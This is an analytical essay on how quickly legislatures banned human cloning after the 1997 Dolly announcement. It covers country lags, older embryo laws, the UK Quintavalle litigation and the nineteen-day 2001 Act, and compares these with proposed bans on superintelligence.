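# How fast legislatures act on anticipated technologies: human cloning after Dolly and frontier AI

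## What cloning is, and what it means to legislate before a technology arrives

Cloning, in the sense that concerns lawmakers, means making a new organism with the same nuclear genes as an existing one. Scientists have cloned sheep, cattle, pigs and other mammals, but nobody has shown that they have produced a cloned human child. Germany nevertheless passed a law in 1990 that made human cloning a crime. A wave of new bills and laws against it began in 1997, after a laboratory in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult. An anticipatory law covers something that nobody has yet done or built. Campaigners and some legislators now want such laws for artificial intelligence (AI), above all for superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. The cloning laws are old enough to date and compare, so they provide a record to compare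 with the much newer law on AI.

### Nuclear transfer and the Dolly announcement

Dolly was cloned by somatic cell nuclear transfer, or nuclear transfer for short. A somatic cell is any cell of the body other than eggs, sperm and the cells that produce them. The technique has five steps.

1. Researchers take a cell from the body of the animal that they want to copy. Dolly's came from the mammary gland of an adult ewe.
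2. They remove the nucleus, the part of a cell that holds most of its genes, from an unfertilized egg of a second animal.
3. They put the nucleus of the body cell into the emptied egg.
4. An electric shock sets the egg dividing, as fertilization by a sperm normally would.
5. Once the egg has grown into a blastocyst, a hollow ball of cells a few days old, they place it in the womb of a third animal, which carries it to birth.

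Dolly had three mothers, one for the genes, one for the egg and one for the pregnancy. She was a very close but imperfect copy of her genetic mother, because the egg also supplied a little DNA from outside its nucleus. Dolly was a Finn Dorset and the ewe that gave birth to her was a Scottish Blackface (CNN, 2017), so the birth mother was clearly not the genetic one. The method was very inefficient, as Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts that lived to adulthood.

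Dolly was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. According to the University of Edinburgh's *The Life of Dolly*, the first mammal cloned by any method was a sheep born in Cambridge in 1984, which came from an embryo cell, and the Roslin Institute, where Dolly was made, cloned two sheep from embryonic cells in 1995. As an embryo grows, its cells specialize into skin, muscle, gland and so on, and biologists did not know whether that change was permanent. Wilmut, Schnieke and colleagues set out to answer this question in *Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells*, and a healthy lamb from a gland cell showed that an egg can undo the change. For legal thinking, the result mattered because cloning from an adult cell copies a known individual rather than an unknown embryo, so people could now at least imagine copying a particular person, living or dead.

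Dolly was born on 5 July 1996. The Roslin team announced her birth on 22 February 1997, a date it chose to fit the publication of the scientific paper in *Nature* on 27 February. For those 232 days, almost nobody outside the project knew the technique existed, so no legislature could have reacted to it. The announcement is therefore the sensible starting point for measuring lag, the time from a stated starting event to the enactment of a law. It was also a trigger event, a public event that puts a subject on the legislative agenda at once. Writing in a law journal, Abel (1998) records that members of Congress and of state legislatures proposed bans on human cloning within weeks, and that much of the public concern seemed to have faded by December.

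### One embryo, two purposes

Most later disputes are about the fifth step. Performing the first four with human cells produces a cloned human embryo, which can be used in two ways. Reproductive cloning means placing the embryo in a womb so that a child is born. Research cloning, which many people call therapeutic cloning, involves no pregnancy. Scientists study the embryo or take stem cells from it. These cells can grow into many kinds of tissue and would match the person who gave the original cell, but taking them normally destroys the embryo.

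Cloning to produce a child and cloning for medical research involve the same laboratory work up to the blastocyst, so a ban on nuclear transfer with human cells stops both. A ban on placing a cloned embryo in a womb stops only the first, but it allows embryos to be created and then forbids the one step that would let them develop. The New Atlantis (2015), an American journal of technology and ethics that published a case for banning both uses, quotes the ethicist Gilbert Meilaender's objection that such a law would "create a class of human beings whose destruction is mandated by law". This objection has force only for readers who already regard a few-day-old embryo as a human being with a claim to life. Others will see a ban on implantation as a precise law that stops the dangerous act and spares useful medicine.

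Two legislators can agree that nobody should clone a child and still vote against each other's bills. In 2001 James Greenwood, a Republican member of the US House of Representatives, sponsored a bill that would have prohibited reproductive cloning for ten years but allowed registered researchers to continue research cloning. Several Democrats supported the bill, but it never came to a vote. The vocabulary was also disputed. The New Atlantis uses the terms "cloning-to-produce-children" and "cloning-for-biomedical-research", which describe both acts as cloning and differ only in the purpose they name, whereas "therapeutic cloning" hints at approval.

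### A forecast from sheep

Dolly was a sheep, so the possibility of cloning a human was still an inference. Abel states it with appropriate caution, saying that a technique that cloned one mammal might clone another. Before Dolly, human cloning had been largely a subject for science fiction, as Knowles (2000) observed in *Science Policy and the Law*.

*From Law and Technology to Law as Technology* argues that the cloning laws answered futures taken directly from science fiction, and that they follow a "Frankenstein myth" in which law rescues a vulnerable humanity from a monstrous technology. This may well describe the mood of 1997, but it fits the following years less well, because lawmakers had more and more evidence on which to base a forecast. By 2002 scientists had cloned five species of mammal, and a panel of the US National Academies could examine the results. The panel also heard from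 three people whose organizations had publicly declared that they intended to clone humans in the near future, with private money and probably outside the United States (National Research Council, *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning*, 2002).

These advocates argued that the animal data did not apply to humans, and pointed to a gene that is imprinted in mice but not in humans. (An imprinted gene is active only in the copy from one parent, and faulty imprinting was a leading suspect in the deformities of cloned animals.) The panel replied that humans have many other imprinted genes, perhaps as many as 100, and that all five species had shown widespread defects, so the cause probably lay in biology that humans share. It also answered the point that ordinary pregnancies often fail, saying that they mostly fail early, whereas clones often fail late in pregnancy or after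 birth. The advocates proposed screening embryos, but the panel objected that many of the necessary tests did not exist. Both sides were making predictions about a procedure that, as the panel acknowledged, had "never been tried in humans", although the panel had far more data.

Laws based on forecasts are unusual. The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses remarks in passing that nobody would have thought a law for vehicles on fixed track necessary before rail transport became technically possible. Her *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) sorts the legal problems that follow technological change into four types: a possible need for special laws, including bans; uncertainty about how existing rules apply; rules that cover too much or too little; and rules whose justification has disappeared. This scheme assumes that the new conduct is already possible. Anticipatory law addresses the first problem before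 the conduct is possible, when the other three are still hypothetical.

### Two ideas about timing

The standard reference on whether to legislate early is *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology policy. He called the problem the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, when society could still control it, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so, and by the time these are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to change, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. Decades later everyone could see the pollution, but whole cities depended on cars.

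The second half of the dilemma, the difficulty of controlling a technology late, comes as much from people as from machinery. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes this difficulty to the "constituencies that have accreted around the technology" and want it to continue. So for any proposed law, it matters how many such constituencies already exist. Reproductive cloning had hardly any in February 1997, because no clinics offered it and no families had children through it. The first half of the dilemma, the difficulty of foreseeing a technology's effects, also applied less to reproductive cloning, because people could object to the act of cloning a person, or to the danger for the child, without foreseeing how a society with many clones would work. Research cloning was harder on both counts, because its benefits were uncertain and some scientists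 wanted to pursue them.

Collingridge proposed ways around his dilemma, though readers often take it as a counsel of despair. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more than they read the rest of his work, much of which concerns these solutions. He advised decision-makers to keep several technical options open, prefer choices they could later correct, and make systems tolerant of error. He also thought that knowledge of a whole class of similar decisions could prevent big mistakes before anyone understood the particular technology. A time-limited ban, which expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it, applies much the same thinking to a statute. Greenwood's bill, with its ten-year limit, is an example.

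The other standard idea is the pacing problem, that law moves more slowly than technology. Larry Downes, a writer on business and technology, stated it as a general law in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), and the Technology Liberation Front blog post *Even Chinese Communists Understand the Fundamental Law of Disruption* (2011) quotes his formula with approval: "Technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally." The name appears in the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a collection edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011). Its introduction gives the example of privacy rules, which are based on a technology that has changed by the time the rules apply.

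Writers on the pacing problem cite cases of two separate failures. Legislatures are slow to start, because they can handle only a few subjects in a session and often wait for a crisis. Once they have acted, they may not revisit the law for decades. In 1958 the US Congress prohibited any food additive that caused cancer in humans or animals, at a time when scientists thought such substances were rare. Later tests suggested that about half of all chemicals could cause some cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, the courts refused to let them, and Congress did not change the law until 1996. The second failure is the greater concern for a legislator who wants to act early, because a law about a technology that does not yet exist is more likely than most to describe it wrongly.

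*The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), a later post on the same blog, suggested that Collingridge's dilemma is in a sense just the pacing problem restated. The two overlap, but faster lawmaking could solve the pacing problem without solving Collingridge's dilemma. A parliament that could pass any law overnight would still face the dilemma, and might well fare worse, because it could act sooner, when it knew less about the technology.

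A race may also be a poor metaphor for law and technology. Bennett Moses points out that it treats both as things at some measurable stage of progress, and that people who use it seldom explain why that makes sense. Fairfield, another legal scholar, describes a rival story in which law is often far ahead, and lawyers and judges wait years for a technology to mature because they think regulating too early would be a mistake. Cloning fits the race metaphor poorly because whether a ban is late or early depends on the event it is measured against. Every new ban came months or years after Dolly, but before the birth of any cloned child.

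### The instruments

How fast a government can act depends a good deal on the type of measure, because some need a parliamentary majority and others need one signature. The faster measures usually bind fewer people.

| Instrument | Who issues it | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Binds everyone in the territory, often with criminal penalties, until the legislature repeals it or it expires |
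| Decree or executive order | A president or government | Binds the executive; reaches private persons only where the constitution or a statute allows, and a successor can usually revoke it |
| Funding ban | A legislature or government | Binds only those who take the money |
| Agency rule | A regulator | Has the force of law, within the powers that a statute gave the agency |
| Guideline | An agency or professional body | Not law in itself, though a breach can cost a grant, a licence or a reputation |
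| Declaration | An international body | A political commitment, normally with no legal force |
| Treaty | States, by agreement | Binds the states that ratify it, once it is in force, and usually reaches individuals through national law |

A funding ban was especially limited as a way to stop cloning, because the relevant skills were in infertility clinics, and most American clinics receive no federal money, as the National Research Council noted. An instrument's name can also mislead. The Declaration of Helsinki (1964), which sets ethical rules for medical research, belongs with the guidelines because it is a code that the World Medical Association wrote for doctors. Policies can also become regulations over time, as those that the US National Institutes of Health adopted in 1966 to protect human research subjects did in 1974.

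### Frontier AI and superintelligence

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that qualifies this year may not qualify next year. A law on frontier AI is only partly anticipatory, because it governs models already on the market and, by extension, more capable successors that nobody has trained yet.

Superintelligence is the closer match for the cloned child. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Andrea Miotti (2026), who heads the campaign group ControlAI, defines it more strongly than usual, as systems that are vastly more capable than humans, act with full autonomy and could overpower a state's security institutions. He wants the United States to prohibit them at home and then seek an international agreement. In autumn 2025 a wide group of scientists and public figures had made a similar demand, announced in the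 Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The British peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath summarizes it as a call to stop work on superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely and controllably. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt urges Britain to take the lead.

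The dispute over research cloning has a counterpart in AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes to halt dangerous advances in capability while preserving access to current, safe applications. Like a ban that covers only reproductive cloning, this requires a legal line between a feared outcome and useful work that depends on the same process. Cloning has a fairly clear line, because an embryo either has been placed in a womb or has not. AI capability rises by degrees, so lawmakers have looked for proxies such as the compute threshold, a legal trigger set by the number of operations used to train a model.

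With both human cloning and superintelligence, lawmakers are asked to act on a forecast of something that does not yet exist. The cloning forecast rested on Dolly, a complete demonstration in another species, while the superintelligence forecast extrapolates from the progress of existing, weaker systems. The politics also differ, because some of the companies that want to build superintelligence are already large, and no industry of that size supported reproductive cloning in 1997. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, applies Collingridge's dilemma to AI and describes governments that must choose between regulating too little, which exposes their citizens to risk, and regulating too much, which drives innovation elsewhere. He notes that by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models that Stanford University's AI index tracked.

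## How soon countries banned human cloning

Most of the countries that banned human cloning after Dolly took more than five years to do it. The main evidence is *Variations and voids* (2004), in which Pattinson and Caulfield examined the law of thirty countries. None permitted reproductive cloning. Twenty-three had a national statute against it, although some of the older statutes concerned embryos in general and covered cloning only by implication. The other seven had no national statute.

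The table below lists the countries by date. The lag runs from 22 February 1997, the day of the Dolly announcement. Most of the exact dates come from UNESCO's *Report of the Working Group of IBC on Human Cloning* (2008), whose annex lists national cloning laws.

| Country | Statute in the 2004 survey | Lag in years | Corrections and notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 1988 | Before Dolly | |
| Germany | 1990 | Before Dolly | |
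| United Kingdom | 1990, 2001 | Before Dolly, in part | |
| Sweden | 1991 | Before Dolly | Implicit; explicit from 2005 |
| Austria | 1992 | Before Dolly | Implicit |
| Iceland | 1996 | Before Dolly | |
| Mexico | 1997 | 0.2 | No explicit national ban |
| Denmark | 1997 | 0.3 | First ban in 1987 |
| Peru | 1997 | 0.4 | Criminal penalties from 2002 |
| Switzerland | 1998 | 1.8 | |
| Israel | 1999 | 1.9 | 29 December 1998; time-limited |
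| Finland | 1999 | 2.7 | |
| Russia | 2002 | 5.1 | Time-limited; lapsed in 2007 |
| Netherlands | 2002 | 5.4 | |
| Australia | 2002 | 5.8 | |
| Greece | 2002 | 5.8 | |
| New Zealand | 2002 | 5 to 6 | New statute in 2004 |
| Belgium | 2003 | 6.2 | |
| Norway | 2003 | 6.8 | 1994 law covered only fertilized eggs |
| South Korea | 2003 | 6.9 | Promulgated in January 2004 |
| Italy | 2003 | 7.0 | Correct year is 2004 |
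| Canada | 2004 | 7.0 | |
| France | 2004 | 7.4 | 1994 laws restricted embryo research |
| China, India, Ireland, Luxembourg, Portugal, Thailand, United States | None | | Portugal legislated in 2006 |

Six countries had a relevant statute before Dolly was announced. Going by the survey's dates, three of the other 24 legislated in 1997, six had done so by the end of 1999, eleven by the end of 2002 and seventeen by the end of 2004. Half of the 24 had legislated once Belgium did so on 11 May 2003, six years and eleven weeks after the announcement.

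None of the 24 countries legislated in 2000 or 2001. The apparent lull between two waves is probably an accident of the small sample. Lithuania, Colombia, Slovenia and Japan passed bans in 2000, and Estonia and Tunisia did so in 2001, but the survey did not cover them.

### Checking the doubtful dates

Two of the three laws of 1997 are poor evidence of how fast a legislature can react. Denmark's is the clearer case. In *Cloning*, Knoppers reviewed thirteen countries' law up to 30 March 1997 and found that Danish statutes of 1987 and 1992 already prohibited research aimed at producing genetically identical human beings, in wording she judged broad enough to cover the Dolly technique. The Danish act of June 1997 therefore came ten years after the country's first ban.

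Mexico's date is wrong for a different reason. Pattinson and Caulfield list its General Health Law of 7 May 1997 as a ban on both reproductive and research cloning. UNESCO found an explicit ban only in the penal code of the Federal District, and reported that Mexican lawyers interpret some federal health rules as prohibiting reproductive cloning. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Mexico* page describes the 1997 law as a ban on fertilizing human eggs for any purpose except reproduction. Read literally, that ban seems not to cover reproductive cloning, because nuclear transfer involves no fertilization and a person who cloned a child would be doing so for reproduction. *Legal and Ethical Approaches to Stem Cell and Cloning Research* (2004) records that Mexican legislators were still drafting a bill against research cloning in April 2003, which would have been unnecessary if the 1997 law had clearly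 banned it.

Article 7 of Peru's General Health Law, dated 9 July 1997, 137 days after Dolly was announced, explicitly prohibits human cloning. The ban was one clause in a general health statute, so the drafters may have added it to a bill that was already under way. Peru added prison sentences to its criminal code in January 2002, according to *South America*, a compilation of the region's laws.

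Pattinson and Caulfield date Austria and Germany by older laws that, in their view, courts would probably have stretched to cover cloning. They say France was in the same position "until very recently", but they date it by its statute of July 2004. That statute amended two laws of July 1994, one of which restricted experiments on embryos. Dating France by its older laws too would put it among the countries that had a law before Dolly.

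Norway's 1994 law prohibited research on fertilized eggs and so did not cover nuclear transfer, which makes 5 December 2003 a fair date for its cloning ban. However, *Europe*, a companion compilation, notes that the 2003 act amended a law of 13 December 2002. If that law already banned cloning, Norway's lag was about a year shorter. Sweden's 1991 law had much the same gap, so on a strict reading Sweden might not belong in the early group either.

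Italy's law is Law 40 of February 2004, and Israel's dates from the last days of 1998. South Korea's date varies by about a year depending on which step is counted. Its National Assembly passed the law on 29 December 2003, the president promulgated it a month later, and it took effect on 1 January 2005.

Moving Denmark and France to the early group and counting Mexico as having no statute leaves 22 countries that had yet to act in February 1997.

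| Time after Dolly | Survey's dates (24 countries) | Corrected dates (22 countries) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 (13%) | 1 (5%) |
| 4 years | 6 (25%) | 4 (18%) |
| 6 years | 11 (46%) | 9 (41%) |
| 8 years | 17 (71%) | 14 (64%) |

These shares can serve as a base rate, the frequency one would expect before looking at the details of a new case. The one-year figure is the least reliable because it rests on Peru alone. The later figures move by only a few points, and the halfway mark shifts from May to December 2003. Sweden and the United Kingdom, which passed a specific act in 2001, could reasonably be counted among the late countries too, but including either changes no share by more than about three points.

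Four of the 22 countries legislated in the first four years, and ten of the remaining 18 in the next four. Spreading the eight-year share evenly over the years would therefore predict far too many early laws. Having a bill before parliament did not guarantee a quick law. Knoppers found that Canada and Switzerland were the only countries in her review with bills on reproductive technology before their parliaments when Dolly was announced, and the Canadian bill would have covered the Dolly technique. Switzerland had a law within two years, while Canada took seven.

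### What distorts the count

Pattinson and Caulfield chose the 30 countries for which they could get reliable information. This method favours rich countries with well-documented legal systems, and 24 of the 30 belonged to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy. Such countries had more reason to legislate than most because they have fertility clinics, embryo researchers and ministries that follow both. The sample therefore overstates how quickly the world acted.

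The survey also records the law in force in 2004, which is not always a country's first, so some countries, such as Denmark, look slower than they were. The problem grows as parliaments replace their statutes. UNESCO's 2008 list gives a 2006 law for Spain and a 2004 law for New Zealand, and taking 2006 as the date of Spain's ban would put it eighteen years too late. Amendments can instead make a ban look earlier than it was. *Europe* dates Slovakia's ban to a health care law of 1994, but UNESCO points out that the clause reproduces the wording of a Council of Europe protocol from January 1998, so Slovak legislators must have added the clause to the law later.

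Leaving out guidelines and regulations has a larger effect than either of these. China's health ministry prohibited reproductive cloning by regulation, India's medical research council did so in guidelines, and Portugal had ratified the Council of Europe's protocol without passing a law of its own. If these three count, 20 of the survey's 24 countries, or 83%, had acted by the end of 2004. This higher figure is the better measure of when governments took a position, while the count of statutes is the better measure of when cloning a child became a crime.

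The number of countries with a ban can also fall, because some bans expire. Russia's law of April 2002 banned human cloning for five years, and the Russian parliament had not renewed the ban by September 2008, more than a year after it lapsed. Israel also passed a five-year ban, but its parliament extended it in March 2004 for another five years.

### Worldwide counts

The Center for Genetics and Society, an American campaign group, says on its undated page *Human Cloning Policies* that about 46 countries have formal bans, less than a quarter of the world's total. In June 2008 the group's director told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that 59 of 192 countries (31%) prohibited reproductive cloning and none expressly allowed it (Hayes 2008, *Is There an Emerging International Consensus*). All thirty OECD members except the United States prohibited it (97%).

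The two figures come from the same organization but are not strictly comparable over time. The older page lists India and Trinidad and Tobago among the countries that had passed legislation, but Pattinson and Caulfield found only guidelines in India, and Hayes marked Trinidad and Tobago's policy as unknown. Hayes counted both statutes and other policies with the force of law. By that standard, 28 of Pattinson and Caulfield's 30 countries prohibited reproductive cloning in 2008, all except Russia and the United States.

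His total is better read as a minimum. Hayes told the subcommittee that the other 133 countries lacked any legal prohibition, but his table marks most of them with a question mark, meaning that their legal position was unknown or unclear. At least two of the 133 did prohibit human cloning by law. UNESCO's list, compiled three months later, includes a Chilean law of September 2006 and an Algerian law of February 2008.

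*Mind the Gap* (Isasi and Knoppers, 2006) surveyed fifty countries, selected because each had adopted a policy on embryo, stem cell or cloning research. It found that all fifty prohibited reproductive cloning, 45 by law and five by guidelines. This is good evidence that governments with a policy in this field agree about reproductive cloning, but it is not evidence of what share of governments have a policy. The survey placed the United States among the five with guidelines, whereas Hayes recorded no American policy.

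The most recent broad survey is the final version of UNESCO's study, which covers 57 countries according to the World Congress for Freedom of Scientific Research's *UNESCO Study on National Legislation concerning Human Cloning* (2009). Fewer than 57 had bans. The 2008 version, for example, included Bulgaria and Poland, for which it listed only laws on research, and Russia, whose ban had expired. All these totals are now old. *Supplementary Appendix Tables SA1-SA6*, a collection of policy texts from around the world, contains a Nigerian statute that forbids nuclear transfer for the purpose of cloning a human being. Nigeria is another country that Hayes marked as unknown.

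UNESCO's dates show that at least eleven countries had passed a first national ban by February 2001, four years after Dolly: Peru, Georgia, Hungary, Switzerland, Israel, El Salvador, Finland, Lithuania, Colombia, Slovenia and Japan. As a rough comparison, that is about 6% of 192 countries, against 18% in the corrected sample. One would expect this gap if countries with no embryo research felt little need to legislate. A base rate from the thirty countries can therefore help forecast how soon a wealthy country with a relevant industry will act, but it would mislead anyone forecasting a worldwide ban.

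### Starting the clock earlier

The choice of starting event affects the answer more than any of these corrections. Lawmakers had considered human cloning well before Dolly was announced in February 1997. In December 1996, the British biologist Anne McLaren told a Council of Europe symposium that cloning by nuclear substitution was among the kinds of research "widely regarded as ethically unacceptable and often prohibited by law".

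One earlier candidate for the starting event is the birth in England, in July 1978, of the first child conceived by in vitro fertilization (IVF). IVF showed that doctors could make a human embryo in a laboratory and have it carried to birth, which anyone who wanted to clone a child would also have to do. If the count starts then, all thirty countries belong in the calculation, and the shares at one, four, six and eight years are all zero, because Denmark, the first to act, took almost nine years. The halfway mark falls in 2002, about 24 years after the starting event instead of six or seven.

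The statutes give some support to this choice, because many of them are fertility laws with a clause on cloning. Examples are the Spanish and Icelandic laws from before Dolly and the Swiss, Greek, Italian and Canadian laws from after. On the corrected dates, fourteen countries legislated within eight years of Dolly, and only Israel, Russia and Australia did so in a statute mainly about cloning or genetic intervention. In the other eleven, part of the lag after 1997 is the time parliament took to settle its whole policy on embryos, IVF or medical research, which it might have needed to do even without Dolly.

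Another possible starting point is 1986, when the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly recommended that member governments forbid "the creation of identical human beings by cloning or any other method". Denmark legislated in 1987, Spain in 1988 and Germany in 1990. Counting from 1986, these early European laws look fast and the later ones very slow, since Belgium, Norway and Italy took about seventeen years.

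A later starting date makes more sense for research cloning, because its main medical purpose became plausible only in 1998, when scientists first extracted stem cells from human embryos. The United Kingdom extended its law to allow research cloning in 2001, and Belgium passed a law permitting it in 2003. As of 2004, they were the only two of the thirty countries that had deliberately passed laws to allow it.

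Dolly remains the best starting event for reproductive cloning, because countries legislated faster after the announcement. Eight of the 30 countries acted in the decade between Denmark's first law and Dolly, and 14 of the remaining 22 acted in the next eight years. This comparison probably overstates Dolly's effect, because more countries were adopting fertility laws in the same period, and those laws were an obvious place for a clause on cloning.

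## Older laws that already covered cloning, and their gaps

Most of the countries that had banned cloning before Dolly did so while regulating IVF clinics and embryo research, because cloning was one of the things a scientist might conceivably do with an embryo in a dish. A 1990 British law required a licence for almost any work on a human embryo outside the body, so a regulator could refuse permission to clone. A German law from the same year made cloning itself a crime. Both laws described embryos as scientists then understood them, which caused problems once Dolly showed that an embryo could start without a sperm.

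### From the Warnock report to the laws of 1990

Britain passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990, twelve years after the first IVF birth. The government had set up a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock in 1982, as a minister later told Parliament (Hansard, 1990). Its members held radically different views on when a person's life begins, so their 1984 report set aside what an embryo is and asked how people should treat it, according to Emily Jackson's *Regulating embryo models in the UK* (2024). The committee thought that having some limits mattered more than where exactly they were set. Warnock also expected scientists to welcome limits fixed in advance, which would protect them from private prosecutions. The report still divided Parliament and the public, as Hammond Browning notes in *Ethics, embryos and evidence* (2015), and the Act did not follow for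 another six years.

The Act made it a crime to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence from a new regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). Because such a rule forbids everything until the regulator allows it, it can cover inventions that its drafters never imagined. Soon after the Dolly announcement, the HFEA declared that the technique needed a licence and that it would issue none for treatment (Pattinson and Kind, 2017, *Using a moot to develop students' understanding of human cloning and statutory interpretation*). Britain therefore appeared to have banned reproductive cloning without a new vote in Parliament.

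Parliament had also prohibited one method of cloning outright. Section 3(3)(d) barred the HFEA from licensing anyone to replace the nucleus of a cell of an embryo with a nucleus taken from another cell. The drafters meant this to outlaw human cloning, but as Progress Educational Trust's *Never mind the law on cloning* explains, it did not cover the method the Roslin team used, which put the nucleus into an unfertilized egg rather than an embryo. Pattinson and Kind add that judges and textbooks describe the transplant of a nucleus, but laboratories actually fuse the whole body cell with the emptied egg, so on a strict reading nobody takes a nucleus "from a cell".

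Germany's Embryo Protection Act is a criminal statute with no licensing body. Section 6 sets a penalty of up to five years in prison for anyone who artificially creates a human embryo with the same genetic information as another embryo, a fetus, or a living or dead person. The offence names no technique, so the drafters did not need to foresee the one used to make Dolly. It has two weak points. A clone has DNA from the egg, so its genetic information is not quite the same as the donor's. Section 8 also describes an embryo as "already" the fertilized egg, and lawyers can argue over whether that word leaves room for embryos created without fertilization.

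Pattinson and Caulfield expect courts to interpret the older laws as covering cloning despite such gaps. This is less certain in Germany than in Britain, because the German constitution forbids judges to extend a criminal offence beyond its wording.

### The Quintavalle case

The British definition had a more obvious gap. The 1990 Act defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", and nuclear transfer involves no fertilization. The government asked for legal advice in 1997, and its barristers said a court would follow the Act's purpose, which was to control the creation and use of embryos, rather than its literal words. But in the Lords debate recorded in Hansard (2001), the Conservative peer Baroness Knight said that a former Attorney-General, a former chairman of the Bar and a law professor who sat on the HFEA were among those who had warned that the Act did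 not cover cloned embryos. In August 2000 the government promised a separate statute against reproductive cloning, and the Labour Party repeated the promise in its 2001 election manifesto, but ministers left the legislation out of their programme for the next session.

The legal challenge came from the ProLife Alliance, which opposed cloning and any destructive use of embryos. It went to court in the name of Bruno Quintavalle and asked for a declaration that the 1990 Act did not apply to cloned embryos. According to Pattinson and Kind, the Alliance reasoned that if the judges left cloning unregulated, Parliament would have to act, and it hoped that Parliament would ban research cloning too. As a fallback, it argued that if the Act did apply, section 3(3)(d) prohibited the technique.

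In *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)* (2001), Mr Justice Crane accepted the main argument and rejected the fallback. He said the government had a powerful case, but he preferred the literal meaning of the words. After the ruling, anyone in Britain could make a cloned human embryo and place it in a woman without breaking the Act. Parliament closed that gap in less than three weeks, according to the dates in the Department of Health's notes on the *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001*.

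| Date | Event | Days after the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2001 | High Court rules that the 1990 Act does not cover cloned embryos | 0 |
| 21 November 2001 | Government introduces a bill in the House of Lords | 6 |
| 26 November 2001 | Lords complete all stages | 11 |
| 29 November 2001 | Commons complete all stages | 14 |
| 4 December 2001 | Royal assent; the Act takes effect | 19 |
| 18 January 2002 | Court of Appeal reverses the ruling | 64 |
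| 13 March 2003 | Law lords confirm the reversal | 483 |

The *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* has one operative section, which makes it an offence to place in a woman a human embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation", with a penalty of up to ten years in prison. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who now calls for a moratorium on superintelligence research, was the minister who took the Act through the Lords.

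### Why it took only nineteen days

Ministers had settled the policy fifteen months earlier and could borrow the key phrases from the 1990 Act. Labour had a majority of more than 160 in the Commons, ordered its members to vote for the bill, and used a timetable motion to fit every stage into one day. The Conservative leadership gave its members a free vote and chose not to oppose the bill. In the debate, recorded in Hansard's *Human Reproductive Cloning Bill [Lords]*, the Labour MP Andy King doubted that any member present would say they favoured human cloning.

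The dispute was over research cloning, which ministers had kept out of the bill. The only recorded vote on the bill itself was on an amendment by Edward Leigh, a Conservative opponent of embryo research. Critics saw this as an attempt to reopen the question of research cloning. The amendment lost by 49 to 288, and the Commons then passed the bill unamended. If the bill had covered research cloning, those votes would have been about its main subject, which a Lords select committee was still examining.

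The resulting law was narrow. Members complained that the bill did not stop anyone from putting a cloned embryo into an animal or an artificial womb, or from exporting one to a clinic abroad. Hazel Blears, the health minister in charge, acknowledged the gaps and promised fuller legislation if the government lost its appeal. John Redwood, a Conservative, replied that it would be better to go to sea "in a boat than in a sieve". The Commons discussed none of the amendments tabled for the committee stage.

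The danger was less immediate than the timetable suggested. Ministers pointed to foreigners who had said they would come to Britain to clone a child. The Italian fertility doctor Severino Antinori was much discussed, and Baroness Knight asked why the Home Secretary could not simply refuse him entry. Ministers also cited an announcement from the United States, made the day before the Lords debate, that the company Advanced Cell Technology had cloned human embryos. Ian Taylor, who had been science minister when Dolly was announced, told the Commons that the company had used 71 eggs from seven women to grow a few embryos, none of which came near the blastocyst stage. Lynne Jones, a Labour MP who supported the bill, saw no need to pass it that day. She thought the unregulated laboratory work was more urgent, since nobody had yet made an embryo fit to implant.

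Nineteen days is therefore a good measure of how fast Parliament could restore a ban it believed it already had. The British lag after the Dolly announcement was four years and nine months, partly because a separate statute could wait while the HFEA's refusal to issue licences under the older law seemed to be enough. The judgment that removed this protection triggered the new statute.

### The older law reinstated

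Six weeks after the emergency law received royal assent, the Court of Appeal removed the reason for it by holding unanimously that the 1990 Act did cover cloned embryos. The law lords, then Britain's highest court, agreed in March 2003. Lord Steyn reasoned that Parliament had wanted comprehensive protection for human embryos, regardless of how they were made. He relied on the principle that a statute is normally "always speaking", meaning that judges apply it to present-day conditions (*Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, 2003).

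The judges did not claim that the word "fertilisation" had acquired a new meaning. *Applying Laws Across Time*, a later legal analysis, argues that the phrase "where fertilisation is complete" could not possibly describe an embryo that nobody had fertilized. The Act could still cover cloned embryos because fertilization was the only way to make an embryo in 1990. The court could therefore treat the phrase as a description of the only case known at the time, with no intention to leave other cases out.

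Progress Educational Trust's *Shoddy judgement from Law Lords* criticises the judgment, arguing that Parliament evidently intended to ban human cloning altogether, since it knew about nuclear replacement in 1990 and made it a crime in section 3(3)(d). The objection has some force, because the judges read the definition of an embryo by its purpose, which brought cloned embryos under the Act, but read the prohibition literally, which left research cloning open to a licence. A defender of the judgment could answer that the Act was designed to combine wide licensing with a few narrow absolute bans. The ProLife Alliance had gone to court to stop research cloning, but its case confirmed that the HFEA could permit it.

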